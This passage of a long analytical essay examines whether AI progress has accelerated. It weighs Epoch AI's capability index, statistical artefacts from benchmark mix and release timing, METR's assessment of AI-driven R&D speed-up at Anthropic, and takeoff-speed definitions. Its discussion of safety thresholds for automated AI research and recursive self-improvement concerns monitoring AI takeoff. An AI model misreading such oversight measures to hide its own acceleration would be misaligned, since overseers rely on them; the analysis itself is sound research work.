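A line with a break always fits at least as well as one without, so Epoch AI used two criteria, AIC and BIC, that penalise extra parameters. The broken line did better on both, and it also did better in 90% of the resampled datasets on AIC and in about 80% on BIC. But the improvement in fit is modest. The published statistics imply that a single straight line explains about 94% of the variation in record scores, compared with 96.5% for the broken line. Epoch AI didn't test a smooth exponential curve, in which progress speeds up throughout the period.

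The estimated break comes five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, but reasoning models could still have caused it. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and found that the record score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others. These lines didn't have to meet, and the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other when o1-mini came out. Extended backwards, the lines cross around February 2024. A method that forces its two lines to meet can therefore place the break months before the release of the models that caused it.

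One record may also have the wrong date. The earlier analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132.3 points in May 2024. The later one gives the May version 127.2 points and a September version 132.7. If the 132.3 score belongs to the September version, correcting the date would probably move the break later.

The record before the break wasn't steady either. Dividing the scores from the earlier analysis into three periods gives:

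| Period | Change in the record | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | 109.0 (GLaM) to 125.8 (GPT-4) | 13 |
| March 2023 to February 2024 | 125.8 to 126.6 (Claude 3 Opus) | 0.8 |
| February 2024 to November 2025 | 126.6 to 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 16 |

On this reading, progress was fast, paused for a year after GPT-4 and then returned to a slightly higher pace. The early scores are too uncertain to confirm this. Epoch AI's range is 89 to 116 for GLaM, a Google language model, and 115 to 133 for GPT-4. Choosing the periods after seeing the data also makes it easier to find a pattern in noise. But a pause followed by a recovery is very different from a lasting acceleration, and the 17 data points don't clearly support either.

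The same pause affects the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4 and ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The highest score among these models rose by 0.3 points in the first year and 11 points in the second. Their average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year in which they improved almost as fast as reasoning models. Non-reasoning models sped up in 2024 too, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation for the bend.

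### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same break in their own data. Progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, a factor of 1.95. When they added the sparse scores from before 2023, the estimated speed-up fell to a factor of about 1.7 and its date moved to the middle of 2024.

They also ran simulations to test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration in AI progress. One simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years. The models' ability rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while the benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded very low and very high scores. They then estimated the models' abilities from the remaining scores, fitted a broken line to the record-setting models and checked whether the later slope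 was steep enough to count as an acceleration.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months if all models sped up. Larger accelerations took only slightly less time to detect. Noise had a much larger effect. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with a constant pace, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method always detects a doubling, then with a 38% false alarm rate an alarm has only about a 40% chance of being right. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. The speed-up in the real data was 1.95 times, just below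 the threshold of two that they had set for an alarm.

These simulations vary only the pace at which models improve, so they can't show whether the method would mistake a change in the benchmarks for a change in the models.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the acceleration more thoroughly. It covers four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score for several mathematics benchmarks, and a score based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models have five attempts to write code without outside tools. For the mathematics and WeirdML scores, the team applied item response theory to individual questions or tasks instead of whole benchmarks.

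The team compared eight descriptions of progress over time. The simplest was one straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed a single line to bend at a date chosen from the data. The other five curved upward at different rates. The mildest was a line whose slope grows logarithmically, followed by quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, and the most extreme was a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

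To compare the curves, the team used cross-validation on later data. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, predicted what came next, added one more observation and repeated. For the index, the first round used data up to June 2024. The main test, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months. This is a harder test than a close fit to the whole record, because a curve that follows random variation in the early data will usually predict the later data badly.

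The team also prepared the data in four ways, because frequent releases can look like faster progress. In one version, they drew a line between successive records and compared the curves day by day instead of release by release. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted the results best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted the results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers' recent training hasn't focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

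Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. These subjects suit reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately targeted them, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. Epoch AI also notes that "reasoning model" is a rough label for several changes that arrived within a few months of one another, including more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning.

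On individual measures, several of the upward curves also did about as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters for takeoff because a single change of pace and a continuing acceleration look similar over two years but diverge widely over ten. Epoch AI's September analysis describes the record since late 2024 as a straight line, which fits a single change better than a continuing acceleration.

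Cross-validation leaves two problems unsolved. The team knew how 2024 had turned out when it decided to give reasoning models their own line. More importantly, it tested the curves on index values estimated from all the scores, early and late. If the scale bends in 2024, a curve with a bend will predict the later values well even if the models improved at a constant pace.

### A scale tilted towards reasoning

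Lewis argues that the scale may have been distorted in this way. The fit can separate better models from easier or steeper benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Without this assumption, the scores can only be used to rank the models. Researchers who combine school tests for different ages into one scale have a similar problem, because their choice of method can determine whether children's progress seems to speed up or slow down with age.

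He considers the exact choice of curve a fairly minor issue. Replacing each model's index value with its rank hardly changes the overall picture, since the two sets of numbers have a correlation of about 0.97. But this is only weak evidence that the choice of curve doesn't affect the apparent pace of progress. A straight line through Epoch AI's record scores also has a correlation of about 0.97 with them, even though the slope of the best-fitting broken line nearly doubles partway along.

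His main concern is that benchmarks change along with the models. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between the best current systems, and many of those introduced in 2024 tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Adding such benchmarks may have changed what the index measures just as reasoning models arrived.

A change in the mix of benchmarks could make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose AI improves steadily by one unit a year at recalling knowledge and by three units a year at reasoning. If knowledge counts for 80% of an index and reasoning for 20%, the index rises by 1.4 units a year. If new benchmarks reverse those weights, it rises by 2.6 units a year. The pace appears to increase by a factor of 1.86, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate, although neither skill improved any faster. These weights are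 invented, and the real index has no explicit weights. But steeper benchmarks and those with more scores have more influence on its ability estimates, so the mix of benchmarks still affects the measured pace.

Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones. Without the penalty on extreme values, the ratio is about 2. If the new benchmarks favour the skills that were improving fastest, part of the models' apparent gain could come from the change of tests. He also notes that WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination.

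The fit estimates each benchmark's discrimination and corrects for it, so higher discrimination isn't in itself a mistake. Lewis accepts that the new benchmarks may be steeper and that the index may have measured the models correctly. The older ones may also look less steep because most of the models tested on them are near the ceiling, where scores hardly change. He calls his evidence far from conclusive and notes that his comparison uses a rough cutoff date and some release dates he had to look up himself.

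On the index, Ho and colleagues estimate that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users found it less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable. Lewis replies that distances between scores depend on the assumptions of the index's statistical model, so there is no reason to expect them to match how impressive an improvement feels.

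### What the available checks show

Ho and colleagues also tried a cut-off straight line as the link function, and it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, which scored slightly better on AIC and BIC. The paper doesn't report how fast ability rises with the straight-line version, or whether the 2024 break remains.

The choice between a logistic curve and a straight line could change the apparent pace of progress. Suppose the record rises from 88% to 95% on an old benchmark in one year, then from 27% to 50% on an equally steep new one in the next. The logistic curve makes these gains almost equal. The straight line makes the second gain more than three times the first, so steady progress looks like an acceleration. The distortion would be similar if the old benchmark were near its floor and the new one near its middle. If the earlier gains were near the middle and the later ones near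 a floor or ceiling, the straight line would make progress appear to slow. Only a full refit can show which effect is stronger in the real data, because changing the curve would also change the estimated steepness of every benchmark.

Ho and colleagues also tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by removing a random selection of them 100 times and refitting the index each time. The overall pace stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the refits, close to the original 0.55. This shows that the average pace doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. The test is weak evidence about the reported acceleration of 2024, however, because random removal leaves the newer benchmarks as focused on reasoning as before.

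In another check, they split benchmarks from 2024 or later into those on which leading developers had reported results and the rest. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, or less than three months of progress, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers' attention to particular tests therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the index much. But both groups of benchmarks date from after the shift that worries Lewis, so the comparison can't detect it.

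The mathematics index is a better test of Lewis' explanation, because a shift from knowledge to mathematics questions can't affect it. It still accelerates, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. Lewis replies that the mathematics index's only benchmark from before 2024 has 30–40% lower discrimination than the later ones, and that the acceleration looks smaller than in the full index. He admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

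Comparing models released at about the same time almost entirely avoids the problem of changing benchmarks. When o1-mini appeared in September 2024, it scored 136.6 points in Epoch AI's data, compared with 130.0 for the best earlier non-reasoning model. In February 2025, the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8, and GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released three days later, scored 137.6. The exact gaps depend on the mix of tests, but they are good evidence that the new training methods raised performance on the kinds of tasks in the index. A one-time gain would produce the same gaps, however, so they are much weaker evidence that the yearly pace of progress doubled.

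### Refitting on fixed sets of benchmarks

The most direct test of Lewis' explanation would be to fit the index to the same models twice, once using only the benchmarks released before 2024 and once using only the later ones. If model progress sped up, both versions should bend at about the same time. If the change of benchmarks caused the bend, each version should give a fairly straight line, steeper for the newer benchmarks.

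Such a test would be hard to carry out. Recent models score near the ceiling on many older benchmarks, and older models score near the floor on many newer ones, so each version would lack good data for half of the period. Lewis didn't try it because, if the bend disappeared after he removed so much data, he couldn't tell whether it had been an artefact or had become too faint to see.

Researchers could fill part of the gap by running older models on the newer benchmarks, with many attempts per question to detect very low success rates. They could also give every model from GPT-4 onwards the same set of questions in each subject, ranging from very easy to very hard, so that the balance between knowledge and reasoning stays the same throughout the record. Refitting those results with both link functions would show whether the bend depends on the assumed curve.

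## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump measured from a few releases

Even on a perfectly spaced index, the record rises only when a company releases a better model. Suppose the best model developers could build improves by 14 points a year, about the recent pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If they release a new one every two months, the record climbs in steps of about 2.3 points. If they wait a year, it stays flat for twelve months and then jumps by 14 points. The underlying progress is the same in both cases, but the second record looks like a plateau followed by a breakthrough.

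The gaps between real releases have varied this much. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 held the top score on the index for about a year, while the median record since February 2024 has lasted about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress comes to 1.9 points.

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If developers release a model once a year, the best available model is six months old on average and scores 7 points below what they could build that day. If they release one every seven weeks, the average gap is less than 1 point. Switching to the faster schedule therefore raises the best available score by about 6 points on average, equal to five months of progress, even though ability improves at the same rate.

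### Eight points in two months

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's previous record-setter, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out on 5 February. The company tracks its models on AECI, an internal version of Epoch AI's index that includes benchmarks outsiders can't see, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public scores.

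To check whether the pace has changed, Anthropic fits a two-piece line, as Epoch AI did, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress.

A forum post about the announcement, *Over eight months of progress in two*, discusses two of Anthropic's ratios:

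| Start of the later line | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by ten weeks hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one, because Mythos Preview is the only record after Opus 4.6. The post's title comes from the larger ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace equals 8.6 months of progress. Its author also read the scores off Anthropic's chart and saw a rise of about 8 points, or six months of progress at the old pace. The two estimates may differ because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through Opus 4.6's actual score.

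Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and described the jump differently in the new model's system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks). A reader of the post quoted the passage, in which Anthropic fits a single line to eight earlier models, up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 is about 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead, which Anthropic considers within the normal error.

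These figures are enough to show how much the slope ratio depends on single models. Assume that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were exactly on the old line, keep that line fixed, and fit the later slope by least squares:

| Models after Opus 4.6 | Ratio with the break at Opus 4.5 | Ratio with the break at Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

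The same few releases can thus show anything from almost no acceleration to more than a tripling of the pace. Anthropic leaves Opus 4.7 out of its own calculation because the model did not beat the record. That follows from the definition of a frontier series, but it means a disappointing release can never lower the slope directly and can only leave a gap until the next record.

### A faster trend or one large model

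The forum post's author thought the Mythos Preview jump was probably an outlier and expected later progress to be only somewhat faster than before. The author also worked out what would follow if the jump were the start of a faster trend.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for the jump. First, the score might be a fluke or the result of Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Second, Anthropic might have increased its training computation by an unusually large amount. Third, AI might have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, which would keep progress fast on benchmarks that test them. Fourth, AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the first two most plausible but couldn't rule out the others.

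The price supports the second explanation. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If so, Anthropic had made gains earlier than it otherwise would have, and its next models should fall back towards the old trend line unless it could keep increasing computation at the same rate.

Opus 4.7 was back on the trend line, but it is a weak test of this prediction. It was probably in a smaller class of model, and it was released too soon after Mythos Preview to benefit much from any help Mythos gave researchers.

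Outside estimates placed Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index, but it was well above trend on Anthropic's. Todd guessed that Anthropic's version contains more programming and other practical computer tasks, on which the model did especially well. A reader objected that both charts used the same data, since the outside estimate had converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale for comparison with OpenAI's and Google's.

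If the reader is right, a different mix of benchmarks can't explain the disagreement, but Anthropic catching up with the rest of the industry can. Suppose the industry's best models improve steadily while one company trails by five points. When that company catches up, its own scores jump by an extra five points, but the industry's best score keeps rising at the same rate. Todd noted that Anthropic had been behind on the public index, so a break in its trend needn't be a break in the trend for AI as a whole.

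In the conversion, Anthropic reportedly gave the score of 130 to the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original, which made its scores too high. This affects comparisons between Mythos Preview and other companies' models, but not the slope ratio, which stays the same however the whole index is rescaled.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human work rather than to AI already speeding up research. In an informal poll, its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Todd trusted a lower estimate of 1.6 times, from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and calculated that a gain of that size would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

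In April, nobody could tell which explanation was right, because a one-off jump looks the same as the first point of a steeper line. Todd therefore proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend.

### METR's look at the unreleased models

By autumn the record was longer. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether progress there had sped up and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, draws on benchmark scores, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

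The scores included three unreleased models that were better than any the public had seen. Anthropic had finished training one in July, another in August or September and the last in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this against other evidence, most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and they limit the claim to well-specified tasks.

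A single jump of 5.8 points, the size of Mythos Preview's, would not be enough to produce a ratio of 1.9. The old pace was 13.6 points a year, so an extra 5.8 points would make 19.4, or 1.4 times the old pace. A ratio of 1.9 requires about 12 extra points. If progress had returned to the old pace after April, the ratio would also have shrunk over time, because the same 5.8 points would be spread over a longer period.

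In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, thezvi accepts that someone with only the public models could see a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that the internal scores of unreleased models rule this out. The commentary also gives Anthropic's earlier estimates of the speed-up, at least 1.5 in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a small Haiku model. At 1.5, a single step could still have accounted for most of the apparent acceleration.

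If the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 treats October 2025 as the known date of the break, it leaves out the uncertainty about that date. Anthropic's two ratios from April show how much the choice of date can matter, although the result should be far less sensitive to it with a year of later scores than it was with two months.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It thinks that most of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's heavy use of AI in research, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess of AI's share of the current acceleration is about 80%.

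Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more productive researchers would have to be for this to be true. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has four steps:

1. Progress comes from more training computation and from better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double progress overall. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
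2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and computation for experiments doesn't speed up, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the required increase grows with time.
4. After several months of faster progress, the increase may therefore need to be around 10 times.

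Anthropic's staff say the best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive, so their reports fit METR's conclusion. The same reasoning explains why few people credited AI with the jump in April. If staff really were four times as productive then, algorithms would have improved twice as fast, and overall progress would have been about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. If they were 1.6 times as productive, as Greenblatt estimates, overall progress would have been less than 1.2 times as fast.

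But the calculation depends on rough assumptions, and the staff estimates come from informal polls and interviews. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind and found that its small sample, framing and coarse answer options made the results weak evidence. People who report a twelvefold gain may be describing the tasks AI helps them with most.

### What could make the estimate wrong

METR says its figure could be too low because some growth rates seem to have increased again recently, further automation may already be speeding up progress, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

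It also gives reasons the figure could be too high. Improvements that had nothing to do with AI may have contributed more than METR thinks. Like most of Epoch AI's measures, AECI concentrates on easily checked tasks, where progress may have been fastest. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

A slow starting period can inflate the ratio. If the old pace was 13.6 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies a new pace of about 26. But if Anthropic's normal pace would have been 17 without some temporary problem, the new pace is only 1.5 times normal. Catching up with competitors would have a similar effect, so the longer record doesn't fully rule that out. METR's data cover one company, so a doubling at Anthropic doesn't show that the industry's best models are improving twice as fast.

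Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

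This uncertainty is a problem for a safety rule with a threshold of exactly two. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied 1.97. An estimate with a margin of error like METR's cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.

Unlike a simple slope ratio, the policy compares the new pace with the fastest extended progress Anthropic achieved without much help from AI, which guards against an unusually slow starting period. It also requires that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner adds that most of the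 relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not.

On 10 November Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card assesses a single model and the filing assesses where the company's research is heading. Forecasts can warn of faster progress earlier than benchmark trends, which show it only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for others to judge them.

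### Filling the gaps between records

The day-by-day comparison in Epoch AI's April study corrects for uneven release dates by giving each day a value on the straight line between one record and the next. If the record is 130 on one date and 137 six months later, the value three months in is 133.5. Carrying the old record forward would keep the value at 130 until the release that set the new one.

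This removes the five-month gain that a busier release schedule produced in the earlier example, because days between releases no longer fall behind the trend. It also gives equal periods equal weight, since a year with one new record and a year with seven both contribute 365 daily values. A fit to the releases themselves would give the second year seven times as much weight. In Anthropic's series, the rise to Mythos Preview would become 61 days of progress at about 48 points a year, a steep but short part of a record several years long.

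The daily values for those 61 days contain no more information than the two models at either end, so a statistical test that treated them as independent measurements would greatly overstate the certainty of its results. To see how easily its rankings change, Epoch AI removes, in turn, each block of consecutive days covering a tenth of the record and checks whether another curve then predicts better. It counts a curve among the best if that curve beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

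Interpolation also can't correct for lucky scores. Suppose random errors of about 2 points affect every model's score. The best of two equally able models will then score about 1 point too high on average, and the best of ten about 3 points too high. More releases therefore raise the record even when ability stays the same, and the interpolated line still passes through the inflated scores. The method also can't fill in the most recent stretch, because the next record isn't known yet.

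Unreleased models are a larger problem. If a company keeps its best systems for internal use, its public scores stall, then jump when it releases one. Interpolation would spread that jump evenly over the gap, but only after the release. Anyone who wanted to know in September 2026 whether Anthropic was speeding up needed the scores of its unreleased models.

A chart that plots models by release date can misstate the pace of progress if the delay between the end of training and release varies. A constant delay would move the whole line to the right without changing its slope. But suppose a company's models improve by 14 points a year, and it finishes one model on 1 January and another on 1 April. If it holds the first until 1 March but releases the second immediately, the two will be 3.5 points apart in ability but only one month apart on the chart. The apparent pace will be 42 points a year,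 three times the real one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's old trend rises 1.1 points a month, so a model's distance from the line depends on the date assigned to it. The chart dates Mythos Preview's score to April, which puts the model 5.8 points above the trend. A June date would put it about 3.5 points above, and a February date 7 or 8 points above.

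Adding unreleased models to the record can introduce a similar error. If a chart dates public models by their release but internal ones by the end of their training, it removes the delay between training and release only for the newest points, which makes the end of the line too steep. The effect would be modest over a full year, though. If the delay is usually two months and the pace hasn't changed, fourteen months of progress would appear to take twelve. That gives a slope ratio of about 1.2, far below METR's estimate of 1.9.

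## The share of work done by AI as a measure of takeoff

A capability index measures how well models do on tests, but takeoff also concerns what AI could do in the wider economy. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) therefore measures takeoff by the share of human cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. Takeoff starts at 20% and ends at 100%. Davidson's median estimate of its length is three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

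The share of work done by AI has a ceiling of 100%, like a test score. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of slow takeoff based on world output, which has no such ceiling. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

### Counting tasks or counting output

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020. A cognitive task is anything the brain does at work, such as a plumber deciding how to fix a leak. AI can "readily" do a task if companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. At a 5% threshold, a single success such as self-driving cars could mark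 the start of takeoff, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

Fixing the weights at their 2020 values keeps AI's share from falling when people move to other work. Suppose AI takes over half of all paid work and people move to the other half. If the weights were updated to match the work people were then paid to do, AI's share would fall back to zero. But fixed weights leave out any new kinds of work. Davidson also knows of no straightforward way to measure the share.

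The end point is also a problem, because the last few tasks may take a long time. If the share rises by one unit of log-odds a year, it goes from 20% to 80% in 2.8 years, to 95% in 4.3 years and to 99% in 6 years, but it never reaches 100%. Davidson uses 100% to mean "approximately all" tasks, but in this example the length of takeoff depends heavily on what share counts as "approximately all".

Christiano's definition avoids this problem but has a sharp cutoff. Suppose world output grows by 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Over the first four years it rises by 94%, so the takeoff is fast. If growth in the third year were 25% instead of 20%, the four-year rise would be 102% and the takeoff would be slow. Davidson treats the ratio between successive doubling times as the key part of this definition. He calls a takeoff fast if one doubling takes at most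 a quarter as long as the one before, and slow if it takes at least half as long. In the figures he uses, world output has taken between 15 and 33 years to double since the early twentieth century. He also measures takeoff by how long yearly output growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that output can also hide steady progress. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output, and AI's output grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then grows by 12% in the first year, 83% in the second and 440% in the third. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, although AI's output grew at a constant rate. Output may also rise long after AI has gained the relevant abilities, or barely rise at all if factories and machines are in short supply. For this reason, Davidson emphasises the share of tasks, though he reports both kinds of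 measure.

### Why the last few percent matter most

Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours and AI takes over half of them. The person can now finish two projects in the time that one used to take. If AI's part takes no time and the remaining human work sets the pace, then for a share f (written as a proportion)

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table compares it with two other assumptions:

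| Share done by AI | Speed-up, 1/(1 − f) | If AI's part takes a tenth of the time it took people | Davidson's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 | 125 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 | 1,000,000 |

In the basic formula, the speed-up rises from 2 to 5 times when AI's share of the work goes from 50% to 80%, and from 20 to 100 times when the share goes from 95% to 99%. A chart of the share would therefore level off just as the work was speeding up most. If a team's speed doubled every year, AI's share would rise from 50% to 75%, then 87.5%, then 93.8%, with the gain halving each year.

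Log-odds are a good scale for the share of work done by AI when that share is high, but not when it is low. Rises from 90% to 99% and from 1% to 10% are both 2.4 units of log-odds, but the first makes the work ten times as fast and the second makes it only 10% faster.

The basic formula assumes that the list of tasks stays the same and that people can switch to whatever AI can't do. It also assumes that AI's part takes almost no time, which matters a great deal when AI does nearly all the work. If AI needs a tenth as long as people did, the project can never go more than ten times as fast. The same limit applies if people spend six minutes reviewing each piece of AI work that would have taken them an hour to do.

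Other assumptions make the speed-up larger. The formula leaves out any gain from doing more of an automated task than before, but many AI copies could do far more of it than people did. In Davidson's growth model, this extra work partly makes up for the scarcity of human work. With unlimited AI and his best guess about the strength of the bottleneck, the speed-up is the cube of the basic figure. Automating half of all tasks could therefore make output two to eight times as large.

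His full model also includes work that neither people nor AI can do, such as that of machines or the computers that run experiments. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work would raise output about sixfold if the stock of machines stayed the same. The speed-up therefore needn't become infinite when AI does 100% of cognitive work, although the basic formula implies that it would.

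Under any of these assumptions, AI can speed up work considerably before it can do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility in AI research.

### Google's share of AI-written code

AI companies publish similar shares for their own work. Google put the share of its new code that AI generates at 25% in October 2024, 50% in fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The first step took about twelve months and the second about six. Whether this is an acceleration could depend on the scale:

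| Scale | First step | Second step | Pace of second step relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 25 | 2.0 times |
| Log-odds | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 times |
| Logarithm of the share | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.2 times |
| Logarithm of 1/(1 − f) | 0.41 | 0.69 | 3.4 times |

The pace doubled whether measured in percentage points or log-odds, because the two steps are symmetrical around 50%. It rose slightly even when measured by the logarithm of the share, which makes the first step look larger than the second.

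The dates are approximate, however. If the 50% figure dates from September 2025, the steps took eleven and seven months, and the pace, measured in percentage points, rose by a factor of 1.6. If it dates from December, they took fourteen and four months, and the factor is 3.5. The meaning of "AI-generated" may also have changed. Programmers first used AI mainly to complete lines they had begun and later gave whole tasks to agents, programs that write and run code on their own. If Google changed what it counted, part of the rise comes from the change in definition.

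The acceleration in this share is therefore fairly convincing, but the share is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. If programmers spend half their time writing code, and AI saves time in proportion to its share, the three figures correspond to speed-ups of 1.14, 1.33 and 1.6. Even at 100%, the speed-up would be only 2. The share can also rise without saving any time. A programmer who writes 100 lines a day by hand and adds 300 lines from AI has a 75% AI share, but still types as much as before. The benefit then depends entirely on the value of the extra 300 lines.

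AI can do a large share of the work without producing the speedup that the basic formula predicts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared code) in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That formula converts an 80% share into a fivefold speedup. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company still didn't believe AI had made its research even twice as fast. One reason is that people have to review the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company describes as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

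### What eight times as much code implies

The amount of code has no ceiling, so it can keep rising after AI's share has levelled off. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote a note estimating what the increase implies for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with the note.

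In his simplest model, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. Their output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code:

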